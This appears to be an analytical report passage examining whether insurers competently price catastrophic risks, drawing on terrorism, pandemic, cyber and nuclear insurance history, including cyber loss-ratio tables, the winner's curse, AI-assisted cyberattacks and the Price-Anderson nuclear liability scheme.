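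Congress meant the Act to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built enough capacity to cover terrorism on their own. They never managed to do without it, and Congress has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 and to raise the $5 million threshold to $10 million from 2029. In September the Senate unanimously approved an extension to 2034 without the higher threshold. The two chambers then had to agree on one version, as Hemenway (2026) notes in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*.

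### Pandemic losses

COVID-19 affected different kinds of insurer very differently, and life insurers came through it fairly well. Their policies generally pay whatever the cause of death, so they already knew that a pandemic would raise claims, and they modelled it using data from past epidemics. European rules also require them to hold enough capital for a year in which an extra 1.5 out of every 1,000 insured people die.

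Life insurers coped with COVID-19 partly because of modelling, but also because the disease mostly killed old people, who tend to have less life insurance than parents of young children. Many life insurers also sell annuities, which cost them less when customers die early. A pandemic that killed mainly young adults would have been a harder test.

Business interruption insurance pays for the profit a company loses when it has to close, typically after a fire. Insurers lost heavily on it. Trout blames their failure to foresee long lockdowns and broken supply chains, and unclear policies that insurers wrongly believed excluded pandemics. (Cyber insurers also suffered, as criminals took advantage of the sudden move to remote work.)

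American judges mostly sided with insurers in disputes over pandemic losses, because standard policies there require physical loss or damage to property. Britain's Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of policyholders in January 2021. Some British policies covered closures caused by an infectious disease within a certain distance of the business, such as 25 miles. The court decided that every case of COVID-19 had contributed equally to the national restrictions, so a single case within that distance could be enough for a claim.

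An insurer might reasonably have priced that clause as if outbreaks at different hotels and restaurants were unrelated. If a local outbreak closed one business in 1,000 each year, an insurer with 10,000 policies would expect ten claims. In 2020 it could have had thousands. Insurers had named the risk and could have charged for it, but they had overlooked accumulation, the risk of many claims at once.

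American insurers had also considered the wider danger from viruses. In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, the organisation that drafts their standard policies wrote an exclusion for losses caused by viruses. Many insurers adopted it, and the others at least had the chance to consider it.

### Are recognised risks priced competently?

Trout argues from the record on terrorism, pandemics, cyber attacks and nuclear accidents that insurers competently price "known unknowns", meaning risks that they recognise but can't measure well. He thinks they fail badly on "unknown unknowns", which they have never considered. He suggests that these failures reflect limits on what anyone could know, since governments, markets and other businesses may have done no better at foreseeing September 11 or the lockdowns. If he is right, there is less reason to worry that insurers will underprice AI catastrophes, because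 people have discussed them for years.

But insurers already knew about terrorism and infectious disease. O'Hare's insurers had priced terrorism cover, and British insurers had written clauses about disease. They misjudged how large one event could be and how many claims it would cause at once. Trout partly concedes this when he describes the unknown as the "scale" of coordinated attacks. Insurers can recognise a type of risk and still misjudge its worst case, which is what matters for a catastrophe layer.

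Half of the conclusion is also true by definition. An insurer can't charge for a risk it has never thought of, so it will always underprice that risk unless it has allowed a margin for surprises. Hindsight can also affect how risks are classified. If American insurers had charged properly for terrorism in the 1990s, it would now look like a known unknown that they handled well. A fair test would classify risks by what insurers wrote in their models, policies and trade press before the losses. By that standard, terrorism before 2001 was at least partly recognised, and insurers still charged next to nothing for it.

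The other half, that insurers price recognised risks competently, also needs evidence. For cyber insurance, Trout relies largely on favourable loss ratios, which are weak evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet. His evidence on nuclear insurance is better. A 1981 study inferred from premiums how often insurers expected a serious accident, and Trout says later accident data showed that their estimate was more accurate than one the government had commissioned. But American nuclear insurers share the risk through a single pool, so their record doesn't reveal what competing insurers would charge. Trout acknowledges that payout limits protect both cyber and nuclear insurers from the worst losses.

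Insurers have also badly underpriced risks they recognised. American liability insurers in the early 1980s knew that claims were hard to predict, and the Lloyd's syndicates that reinsured one another knew that disasters could happen. Trout's four cases include neither episode.

After the 2001 attacks made the risk of terrorism clear, most insurers tried to stop covering it. They returned when the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act required them to offer cover and committed the government to sharing the losses. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether private cover would remain available and affordable without the Act. Insurers that recognise a catastrophic risk may therefore refuse to cover it instead of pricing it competently. Because the government shares the losses, the terrorism market can't show what insurers would charge if they had to bear the whole risk.

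Underwriters can leave a risk out of their prices even when it is publicly discussed. Trout and colleagues (2026) describe the risk from frontier AI agents as "largely unpriced and invisible" within existing policies. They cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but together they suggest that underwriters may be too confident in how well their customers manage AI risk.

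Recognizing the risk of AI catastrophes could even make the winner's curse possible. While insurers ignore the risk, they all charge nothing for it and have no estimates to disagree about. Once they start to estimate its probability, the insurer with the lowest estimate can win the business. Trout wants insurers to search systematically for new threats, partly on the model of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. That should reduce the number of risks they overlook, but several insurers could study the same threat carefully and still disagree tenfold about its probability.

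## Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays when criminals break into a company's computers or when its systems fail. It is probably the closest comparison to insurance for AI disasters. The threat changes fast, insurers have little data about it, and a flaw in one widely used program could hit thousands of customers at once. More than a hundred insurance groups compete to sell cyber insurance in the United States, and it has no government backstop of its own.

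### How insurers priced cyber risk without data

Insurers began selling cyber cover in the late 1990s. Demand grew after 2003, when California began requiring companies to tell people if someone had stolen their personal data, and other states followed. A typical policy covers the cost of restoring the company's files, the profit it loses while its systems are down, and claims from customers whose data leaked.

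In filings with American regulators, some insurers said they had based their rates on competitors' prices or on other kinds of liability cover. Insurers usually set a base premium from the customer's revenue, multiplied it by a factor for the sector, and adjusted the result using a security questionnaire. If the base premium for a company with $100 million of revenue is $10,000, a hospital that size might pay 1.5 times as much because it holds medical records, then get 10% off for good answers, for a final premium of $13,500. The price depends mostly on size and sector, and very little on the hospital's actual security.

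*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) reports that researchers have doubted for years that insurers can estimate a company's probable loss from its questionnaire answers. The paper tests publicly visible information about companies and finds that even some measures drawn from customer reviews are significantly related to cyber risk. Insurers also learn less from past claims than they could. Lawyers who manage the response to a break-in often avoid written reports because plaintiffs could use them in court, so the insurer may pay without learning what went wrong. Trout and colleagues add that insurers kept their incident data from one another until 2021, when several large ones set up a company to pool it.

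Insurers protected themselves mainly by limiting what they could owe. Policies have an overall limit, sublimits that cap particular kinds of loss, and waiting periods, so the insurer may owe nothing for an outage of a few hours. They also commonly exclude losses from war and from the failure of infrastructure such as the power grid. Trout and colleagues report that among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach. A premium can therefore be adequate for the insurer and still reflect only a small part of the harm.

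### Prices and claims since 2017

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators, collects results from insurers based in the United States. The premiums below come from the 2021 and 2025 editions of the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, except those for 2025, which come from Hinton (2026), *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. The loss ratio for 2017 comes from Trout, and those for 2019 and 2020 come from the NAIC. The loss ratios for 2021 and 2022 come from the broker Aon's *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends*. The last two are AM Best's, as reported in Mixides (2026), *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*.

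| Year | Premiums | Average premium per policy | Loss ratio | Approximate claims cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.89 billion | $726 | 32.4% | $240 |
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | $682 | 44.6% | $300 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | $685 | 66.9% | $460 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | $1,288 | 67% | $860 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | $1,856 | 45% | $840 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | $1,621 | 48.7% | $790 |
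| 2025 | $7.46 billion | $1,277 | 53.0% | $680 |

The last column is the loss ratio multiplied by the average premium. It is somewhat too high for 2020 to 2022, because insurers calculate loss ratios from premiums for cover they have already provided. Those premiums lag behind sales in a growing market. The averages also mix large policies with tiny ones. The number of small cyber add-ons to other business policies rose by 54% in 2025, which probably explains much of that year's fall in the average premium.

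Trout considers a loss ratio of 40% to 60% normal and one below 40% a sign that insurers may be charging too much. By that standard, cyber cover was overpriced in 2017, which would make sense if insurers were still adding an ambiguity load to an unfamiliar risk. The load seems to have shrunk as they became used to the business, and the average premium fell by 14% between 2016 and 2019.

Cyber insurers began raising prices and restricting coverage in 2020, when ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, became far more common and expensive. Among the 20 largest insurance groups, loss ratios that year ranged from 24.6% to 114.1%. Brokers reported price rises of 10% to 30% in the last quarter of 2020, and the average renewal in early 2021 cost 18% more. Insurers also cut coverage limits from $10 million to $5 million for some sectors, made customers bear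 more of each loss, and began scanning applicants' networks themselves.

These measures worked quickly. Premiums tripled in the three years to 2022, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Best's Market Segment Report*, which also credits stricter underwriting and fewer ransomware attacks for the return to profit. AIG's loss ratio on separate cyber policies fell from 131.8% in 2021 to 47.8% in 2022 (Carrier Management, 2023).

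High profits then attracted competitors. The broker Howden estimated in 2025 that rates worldwide had fallen by 22% since their peak in mid-2022, while claims and expenses together still took only about 70% of premiums. The broker Marsh reported that global cyber rates fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the 13th quarterly fall in a row. American rates were flat, ending their decline (Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*).

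American premiums rose slightly in 2025, but Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) attributes the increase to one insurer, Beazley, moving existing business from an offshore company to an American one. That year the loss ratio passed 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. Christopher Graham, an analyst at AM Best, pointed out that insurers raised prices immediately during that surge, but this time they were making larger price cuts as losses rose.

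### Whether the pandemic explains 2020 and 2021

Trout concludes from this history that insurers price cyber risk fairly well in total. He attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the sudden move to remote work during COVID-19. If he is right, insurers failed to foresee a pandemic but had judged cyber risk about right. As evidence, he notes that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels.

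Loss ratios fell, but mostly because customers paid much more. The average premium more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, and the claims cost per policy rose to about two and a half times its 2019 level. In Hinton's figures, the number of claims was more than six times as high in 2025 as in 2017, while the number of policies only a little more than doubled. Customers may have bought more generous cover, and general inflation accounts for some of the rise in cost. Still, most of the increase has lasted, whereas a temporary side effect of lockdowns should have faded by 2024.

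Claims were also rising before the pandemic. Between 2017 and 2019, the average premium fell by 6% while the claims cost per policy rose by more than a quarter. Ransomware gangs had turned to large organisations by 2018, and in late 2019 they began threatening to publish stolen data, so even victims with good backups had a reason to pay. An insurer reviewing its results at the end of 2019 could have seen that prices were falling while claims rose.

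The pandemic does not easily explain losses in the French market either. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) gives loss ratios of 45% in 2020, 36% in 2021 and 100% in 2022 for medium-sized companies there. France had strict lockdowns in 2020 and 2021, but the loss ratio jumped in 2022. The market is small enough for a few claims to cause such a jump, so this is weaker evidence than the American trend.

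Claims files often record how the attackers got in, so they could largely settle the question. If most of the extra claims in 2020 and 2021 began with remote-access systems that companies had set up in a hurry, Trout would be right about the cause. If the attackers mainly used methods that were already common in 2019, insurers had missed a trend in their own business. Most likely, the pandemic sped up a rise that was already under way.

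In more recent work, Trout and colleagues give competition a larger role. They argue that competition in a soft market makes it harder for underwriters to insist on good security. They also argue that if reinsurers and regulators had pressed for minimum standards, insurers might have spread multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) much earlier and softened the ransomware surge. On this account, insurers undercut one another on security requirements as well as on price.

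### Pricing one company's security

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, are more pessimistic about this market. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that insurers never learned to price the security of individual companies, and that they would have the same trouble with AI developers.

Trout concedes much of this. He says that accurate pricing in total is little evidence that each customer is priced accurately, and he accepts that AI will be a hard case. But he replies that crude measures such as size and sector still keep loss ratios under control and can limit how much a company does. An insurer that can't price a precaution can also require it, as cyber insurers eventually did with multi-factor authentication.

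Both sides could therefore be right. An insurer that charges every hospital of a given size the same premium may collect enough in total while overcharging the careful hospitals and undercharging the careless ones. To test this, a researcher could take companies of the same size and sector, group them by how good their security was when they bought the policy, and compare the groups' loss ratios. The ratios should be similar if insurers price security well, and much higher for the careless group if they don't. Insurers have the records for this test but don't publish them.

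An insurer's overall loss ratio is a poor measure of how well it judges its customers' security. Starr, one of the larger American sellers of cyber insurance, had a loss ratio of 96% in 2024 and under 4% in 2025. Its judgment is unlikely to have improved that much in a year, and a few large claims or corrections to old estimates can produce swings like that. Berkshire Hathaway's loss ratio was 86% in 2024 and 88% in 2025, but two bad years could also be bad luck.

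The winner's curse can easily arise when insurers misjudge individual customers. A hospital with poor security can collect several quotes and buy from the insurer that noticed the fewest of its weaknesses. If every insurer has this problem, they can all raise prices until total premiums are adequate, but careful customers then pay for careless ones, and some of the careful ones may leave. Fred Eslami of AM Best says that for several years large companies with sophisticated protection have moved some or all of their cyber cover into captives, insurers that they own themselves. The customers who remain are likely to be worse risks on average than before.

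### The largest events so far

Two cyberattacks in 2017 spread around the world within days. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, cost insurers about $60 million, and NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies such as the drug maker Merck, cost them about $3 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and insured losses were between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Trout argues that insurers had successfully priced in such events, because the loss ratio in 2017 was only 32.4% and prices didn't jump after any of them.

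This can't be right for NotPetya. Cyber insurers in the United States collected $1.89 billion in 2017, so a loss ratio of 32.4% means all their claims for the year came to about $610 million. Most of the $3 billion must have fallen on other policies. Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion, under property policies that didn't name cyber attacks. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts, because the American and British governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. New Jersey courts ruled that the exclusion didn't apply, and Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024. NotPetya was largely a case of silent coverage, so the cyber loss ratio for 2017 leaves out most of its insured losses.

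Insurers responded by rewriting the exclusion. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Future loss ratios will therefore be less informative about extreme attacks, because losses from some of the worst would no longer be insured.

The CrowdStrike outage is a better test of cyber insurers. They handled it easily, but even the highest estimate of the insured loss was about a tenth of the nearly $15 billion that customers worldwide paid for cyber cover in 2024.

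### A catastrophe that hasn't happened

Trout collects seven estimates of what a cyber catastrophe would cost. Four count insured losses: £20 billion worldwide (2014), $23.8 billion in the United States (2019), £29 billion in Britain (2022) and $30 billion in the United States (2023). Two count damage to the American economy over five years, and each exceeds $1 trillion. The seventh is a once-in-a-century loss of $270 billion to $350 billion for the world's financial sector. Trout thinks the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten once these differences in definition are removed.

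The $30 billion estimate came from Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, and is for a loss expected only once in 250 years. No cyber event has come near it. NotPetya cost a tenth as much, and most of that fell outside cyber insurance. If the estimate is right, there is a 96% chance of getting through any ten years without such a loss, so the fact that none has happened yet is no evidence that insurers have charged enough for it.

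A rough calculation suggests that American cyber premiums may have been high enough in 2025 to cover catastrophe risk. They came to $9.46 billion, including those of foreign insurers. If claims took 53% and expenses the usual quarter, insurers had about 22% left, or $2.1 billion. A once-in-250-years loss of $30 billion adds at least $120 million a year to expected losses. The capital to cover it adds $1.5 billion, if insurers charge 5% of the $30 billion, the brokers' rule of thumb for hurricanes. The total of about $1.6 billion is less than the $2.1 billion left.

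The money available for catastrophes would only narrowly cover the expected loss and the capital charge. Their total runs from about $1 billion with a 3% capital charge to $3.7 billion with a 12% charge. If the true frequency were once in 50 years, the expected loss alone would be $600 million, and even a 5% capital charge would leave no margin. Losses between the size of NotPetya and $30 billion would also need some of the money. However, insurers with many other kinds of business need less capital for cyber than this calculation assumes. Prices in 2025 look roughly adequate if Coalition's figure is right, but they leave little room for further cuts.

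The calculation also shows how easily competition could remove the charge for catastrophe without anyone noticing. At a loss ratio of 70%, insurers would still break even in every ordinary year, so their accounts would look unremarkable, but they would be collecting almost nothing to cover a catastrophic one.

### AI-assisted attacks

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Attackers had already been getting faster. They needed 2.3 years on average to exploit a flaw in 2018 and now need about 10 hours, according to Hinton's summary of the NAIC's 2026 report. Companies fully fixed only 26% of the most critical flaws, down from 38%. The NAIC says rate cuts don't yet reflect these trends.

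Some insurers agree. Adrien Robinson, head of global specialty at The Hartford, said that prices seemed "a little disconnected" from the risk and that the market had been very competitive for several years (Snape, in *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing*). He compared this to how parts of the industry let short-term pricing drift from climate trends. Tim Nunziata of Nationwide said that rates had been falling for about three years, although conditions were starting to stabilise. Bob Parisi of the reinsurer Munich Re said that the market had not yet had its equivalent of Hurricane Katrina. He also said that insurers typically don't exclude a break-in just because AI caused it, so existing policies would cover an increase in such attacks.

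Executives who sell insurance have an interest in higher prices, and sellers in any soft market tend to call it irrational. Their own companies were also still selling at these prices. AM Best has less to gain, but it also warned that falling prices and rising losses could test whether rates were adequate. The rating agency Moody's is concerned that cyber exposure is creeping into property and liability policies that were never meant to cover it, according to *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026). That would repeat the mistake that NotPetya exposed.

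Ordinary claims don't yet show a clear effect from AI. According to Chubb's figures, the average claim among companies with at least $1 billion of revenue doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, while the number of claims per 100 policies fell from 15 to 10. So the cost per 100 policies rose from about $33 million to $44 million. Among smaller companies, the average claim fell by about a third. Nunziata points out that companies can use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, which may be part of the reason.

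The stronger case for higher prices is that one event could cause losses at many insured companies at once. Three companies run more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025. If AI lets attackers exploit a shared flaw at thousands of companies before anyone can repair it, a $30 billion loss becomes more likely, but last year's claims would not reflect that. Insurers may have begun to react. Marsh reported that underwriters were scrutinizing AI-related cyber risks especially closely in the third quarter of 2026, when American rates stopped falling.

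### Winner's curse or ordinary cycle

Pricing for everyday cyber losses has looked much more like a cycle than a winner's curse. Insurers as a group underestimated ransomware, then raised prices, and later cut them as profits drew in competitors. The correction took about two years because most claims arrived soon after the attacks, whereas American liability insurers in the 1980s needed about five.

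The capital-shock explanation of cycles doesn't fit the price rises. Cyber made up 0.38% of American property and casualty premiums in 2020, so its losses could hardly have drained insurers' capital. Insurers raised prices because they had changed their minds about the risk. Plentiful capital fits the later price cuts better. In the third quarter of 2026, commercial insurance of all kinds was 5% cheaper worldwide, property insurance was 10% cheaper, and cyber insurance was 4% cheaper. If optimism about cyber risk were driving the cuts, cyber prices should be falling faster than the rest.

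If there is a winner's curse, the insurers that gain the most business should have the worst results. As a crude check, among the 20 largest sellers listed by the NAIC, the nine that moved up the rankings in 2024 had an average loss ratio of 42% that year, and the five that moved down averaged 63%. This is the opposite of what the curse predicts, but insurers that had already lost money were probably withdrawing, as in the malpractice market of the 1990s. Evidence from individual companies is mixed. At-Bay rose from 32nd to seventh in 2024, and its loss ratio then climbed from 56% to 73%. Beazley rose from 16th to second in 2025 with a loss ratio of 16%, but it had mostly moved business it already owned. A proper test would need data on losing quotes as well as winning ones.

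Reinsurance makes insurers more likely to misprice risk together than alone. Cyber insurers passed 50% to 65% of their premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and five reinsurers take about 62% of that business. Reinsurers often accept a fixed share of both premiums and claims, so they see the results of many competing insurers and can refuse to support one that charges far too little. However, if the few large reinsurers misjudge a catastrophe, they can lead the whole market to misprice it. Trout and colleagues accuse reinsurers of tolerating lax underwriting by the insurers they support.

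This evidence doesn't show that insurers charge enough for the catastrophe itself. Informed estimates may differ by a factor of ten, about as widely as the bidders disagreed over oil leases. Claims corrected the price of ransomware cover within two years, but insurers have no equivalent claims to correct the price of a loss that comes once in 250 years. The winner's curse therefore remains possible, and the loss ratios from 2017 to 2025 can't confirm it or rule it out.

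## Nuclear insurance

Unlike American cyber insurers, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has no competitors. It is a pool, and the only seller of liability cover for the country's nuclear power plants. It insures a few dozen sites and has dealt with one serious reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The winner's curse can't push down the prices of a sole seller, so ANI's record is evidence of how insurers price a rare catastrophe when they aren't trying to undercut one another.

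### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for one accident at $560 million. According to Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, private insurers would provide only $60 million of this, so the government promised the other $500 million.

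Reactor operators have since taken over the government's share. Under the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, operators who must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell must also promise further payments after an accident. The operators of all large reactors in the country make these payments, called retrospective premiums, wherever the accident happened. The current amounts below are from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

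| Harm to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers, under the site's policy |
| Next $15 billion | All 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million each |
| Next $750 million | The same reactors, up to about $7.9 million more each |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to provide relief |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the rest equally, at $100 million per reactor. The charge for the reactor that caused the accident is 1% of the total, the same as for one that ran perfectly. Like the guarantee funds, this makes careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones.

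It also gives operators a strong reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. Trout describes how INPO once got a utility's chief executive fired by showing warnings that management had ignored to the company's board and the NRC.

Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the scheme was badly underfunded and that deferred premiums created only an illusion of coverage. Their complaint about the amount has lost some force, since the charge was limited to $5 million per reactor in 1981 and has since risen. But deferred premiums are still less reliable than money already collected, because a bad enough accident could close many other reactors, as Fukushima did in Japan, and leave their owners short of cash when the premiums came due.

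### One pool for every plant

Insurers founded American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) in 1956 to combine their capacity, according to an ANI representative in an interview published by WTW (2026). Each member takes a share of the risk. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers don't face the silent coverage (liability for risks a policy neither names nor excludes) that ruined their asbestos business. Insurers can see nearly all of the pool's exposure.

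Sharing the risk makes it small for each company. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues calculated in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (1981), a study for the NRC, that one accident could have cost ANI $460 million in 1980, half of it reinsured abroad. The other half was about 4% of that year's profits at the large insurers they studied.

A pool without rivals can also recover a loss from later premiums. In a competitive market, a new insurer with no losses to recover could undercut an insurer that tried this. After Three Mile Island, American Nuclear Insurers raised its maximum cover from $140 million to $160 million, whereas terrorism insurers rushed to leave their market after the 2001 attacks. However, Three Mile Island caused a much smaller loss than the attacks did, eventually costing the pool about $71 million, roughly half of its limit.

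Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect the plants, partly to gather information for setting premiums, and share their recommendations with the operators, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. The inspections determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium. Trout cites research by John Gudgel showing that the factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index from INPO.

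The link with INPO's index is the more persuasive evidence. ANI's engineers can read NRC reports, so they may just be agreeing with what the regulator has published, but INPO usually keeps its index private. Still, ANI, the NRC and INPO could all overlook the same dangers, and there have been too few accidents to check their judgments. A correlation also doesn't show that the surcharges are large enough. In 1981 the premium for a single reactor ranged from $273,000 to $750,000, but Chernick and colleagues attributed most of the variation to reactor size and to the people and property nearby.

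### The accident rate implied by the premiums

Trout's main evidence that insurers price nuclear risk well comes from the same 1981 study. Chernick and colleagues were designing insurance for the cost of closing damaged plants, and they worked backwards from existing premiums to how often insurers seemed to expect a large claim:

implied frequency = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of losses from large accidents ÷ average cost of a large accident

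The average liability premium for a single reactor was $380,000. After subtracting 30% for expenses, $266,000 was left, nearly all of it for large accidents. If such an accident cost insurers $73 million to $93 million, the premium would pay for one every 280 to 350 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). After accounting for investment income, refunds and property insurance, the researchers settled on a rate of about one accident in 400 reactor-years, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750.

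The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, directed by Norman Rasmussen, traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core. It put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, 50 times lower.

| Basis of estimate | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1973 | Accident costing insurers $40 million to $95 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| Premiums in 1973 | Accident costing insurers $25 million | 1 in 1,060 |
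| Premiums in 1981 | Large insured accident | 1 in 400 |
| Reactor Safety Study | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study | Accident causing $25 million of damage | 1 in 33,000 |
| Near misses and accidents, 1969–1979 | Severe core damage | 1 in 220 to 1 in 590 |

The 1981 figure is little evidence of foresight, because insurers set those premiums after Three Mile Island. By early 1981, American reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years and had one such accident. Anyone could have divided one accident by 517 reactor-years and got a figure close to one in 400.

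The 1973 figures are a fairer test. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, worked out the one in 1,700 for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island. Wood applied his method to cheaper accidents, because the accident there had by then led to $25 million in settled claims. If the true rate of such accidents was one in 1,060 reactor-years, there was a 38% chance of at least one in the first 500. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one in 33,000, the chance was 1.5%. A single accident can't show whether one in 1,060 was too low, but it is strong evidence against one in 33,000, so the insurers had come much closer than the government.

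Trout also cites a 1992 NRC review of actual events as showing that the insurers had been more accurate. That review, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992), doesn't mention insurers. It reports that the risk fell substantially after the 1970s and warns that the absolute level of risk is very uncertain, so it supports the insurers only indirectly.

The last row of the table supports them better. It comes from a study that the NRC (1982) sent to its licensing boards, covering events that could have led to severe core damage. But INPO thought the study's estimate was 30 times too high, according to a letter held by the NRC (1983). INPO reached its lower figure partly by giving credit for repairs made after the accidents, and by adding reactor-years up to 1982 but no near misses from those years. Its figure therefore fits the improved reactors of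 the 1980s better than those insurers had been covering.

American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another accident like Three Mile Island. If the rate had stayed at one accident per 400 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be less than one in 50,000. Either reactors became far safer, as the 1992 review suggests, or the 1981 figure was too high.

### Expenses and the charge for risk

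A premium covers more than expected claims, so a frequency inferred from it will be too high unless the calculation removes everything else. Expenses don't seem to cause such an overestimate here. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, which describes how the industry set its property rates, gives a combined load of 33.6% for expenses, profit and contingencies, close to the 30% that Chernick and colleagues removed. Actual expenses on ANI's property business had averaged only 16.5%, so the 30% deduction may have been too large and made the inferred frequency slightly too low.

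The charge for risk is harder to rule out. Chernick and colleagues assumed there was none beyond the 30%, because each member's possible loss was small. Wood points to a sign of one in 1973 prices, which stopped falling at $1,000 per million dollars of cover once the limit passed $40 million, even though larger accidents should be rarer. The pools' general manager had said that no company would tie up its money for less. That price was apparently a minimum charge for capital, so insurers may have thought the chance of an accident was well below one in 1,700.

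If insurers in 1981 charged 2.69 times the expected loss, as investors in catastrophe bonds do, they expected a large accident about once in 1,100 reactor-years. If they instead applied the ninefold load that Hogarth and Kunreuther's actuaries charged for an ambiguous risk, they expected one in 3,600, still more than five times the official rate. The charge for risk could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

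The two figures also describe different events. Insurers can face large claims after an accident that doesn't melt the core, which might make their figure higher. But the Reactor Safety Study estimated that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. Chernick and colleagues calculated that the study's melt rate would justify a premium of only about $12,700, even if every melt used up the whole $160 million of cover. The actual average premium was 30 times that.

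Nuclear premiums are very low compared with those for other catastrophe insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. Under the reinsurance brokers' rule of thumb, the charge for capital alone would be $25 million. Spreading the loss among many companies and over many years of premiums seems to make the capital much cheaper.

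### Harm above the limits

The private limit has fallen behind inflation. The $60 million that insurers offered in 1957 would be nearly $700 million in today's money, so the current $500 million limit is worth over a quarter less. Trout notes that ANI has been passing less of its risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence, but it hasn't offered much more cover. Because the Act requires operators to buy what private insurers will sell, the pool's caution also keeps the legal requirement low.

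The cap on total liability has risen about two and a half times in real terms, but the increase came from operators' promises to cover one another's liabilities. No one's premium reflects harm above the cap.

The expected harm above the old $560 million cap depends almost entirely on whose accident estimates one believes. Wood tabulates the chances of very large losses according to the official Reactor Safety Study and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power. Interpolating between his figures puts this harm at roughly $4,000 per reactor-year by the official estimates and roughly $500,000 by the critics' estimates, and the higher figure exceeds the whole average premium for the cover below the cap.

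Both estimates value an immediate death at only $300,000 and a cancer death at $150,000, so they are probably too low. They also leave out the cost of capital, which would be large for such rare losses. The cap has since risen much faster than prices, so less harm now lies above it. But because the estimates differ a hundredfold, premiums could look accurate while the unpriced harm was either trivial or larger than all the harm insurers were charging for.

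### The price of having no rivals

A pool without competitors could charge too much. The United States has had one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years so far, which implies an expected loss of at most $100,000 a year on a $500 million limit. After expenses of 30%, the 2025 premium leaves about $770,000. But part of that pays for capital, and a record with a single accident is weak evidence that the true rate is so low.

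After ten years, ANI also refunds the premiums it hasn't needed for claims. Chernick and colleagues calculated that at 1980 interest rates, a dollar refunded ten years later was worth only 34 cents when the operator paid it.

The closest thing to a competing price came from mutuals owned by the utilities. In 1981 one of them, Nuclear Mutual Limited, charged about $3,700 per million dollars of property cover, based on the premium for a single plant, while ANI charged between $3,300 and $5,800. The mutual spent about half as large a share on expenses as ANI and refunded unused premiums after one year, so it was probably much cheaper in years without an accident. But after an accident it could bill members for up to 14 times their annual premium. Another mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is now the only company selling the property cover that the NRC requires. No mutual competes with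 ANI for liability cover, and Trout suggests regulating premiums or encouraging a mutual where a monopoly might abuse its position.

The case for removing competition is clearest in the years just before Three Mile Island, when the pool kept one optimistic estimate from setting the price. An insurer that believed the Reactor Safety Study could have offered the full cover for a small fraction of the pool's price and expected a profit, even after tripling its estimate to pay for capital. If operators had been free to take the lowest quote, that insurer might have been insuring most of the country's reactors when the accident happened in 1979.

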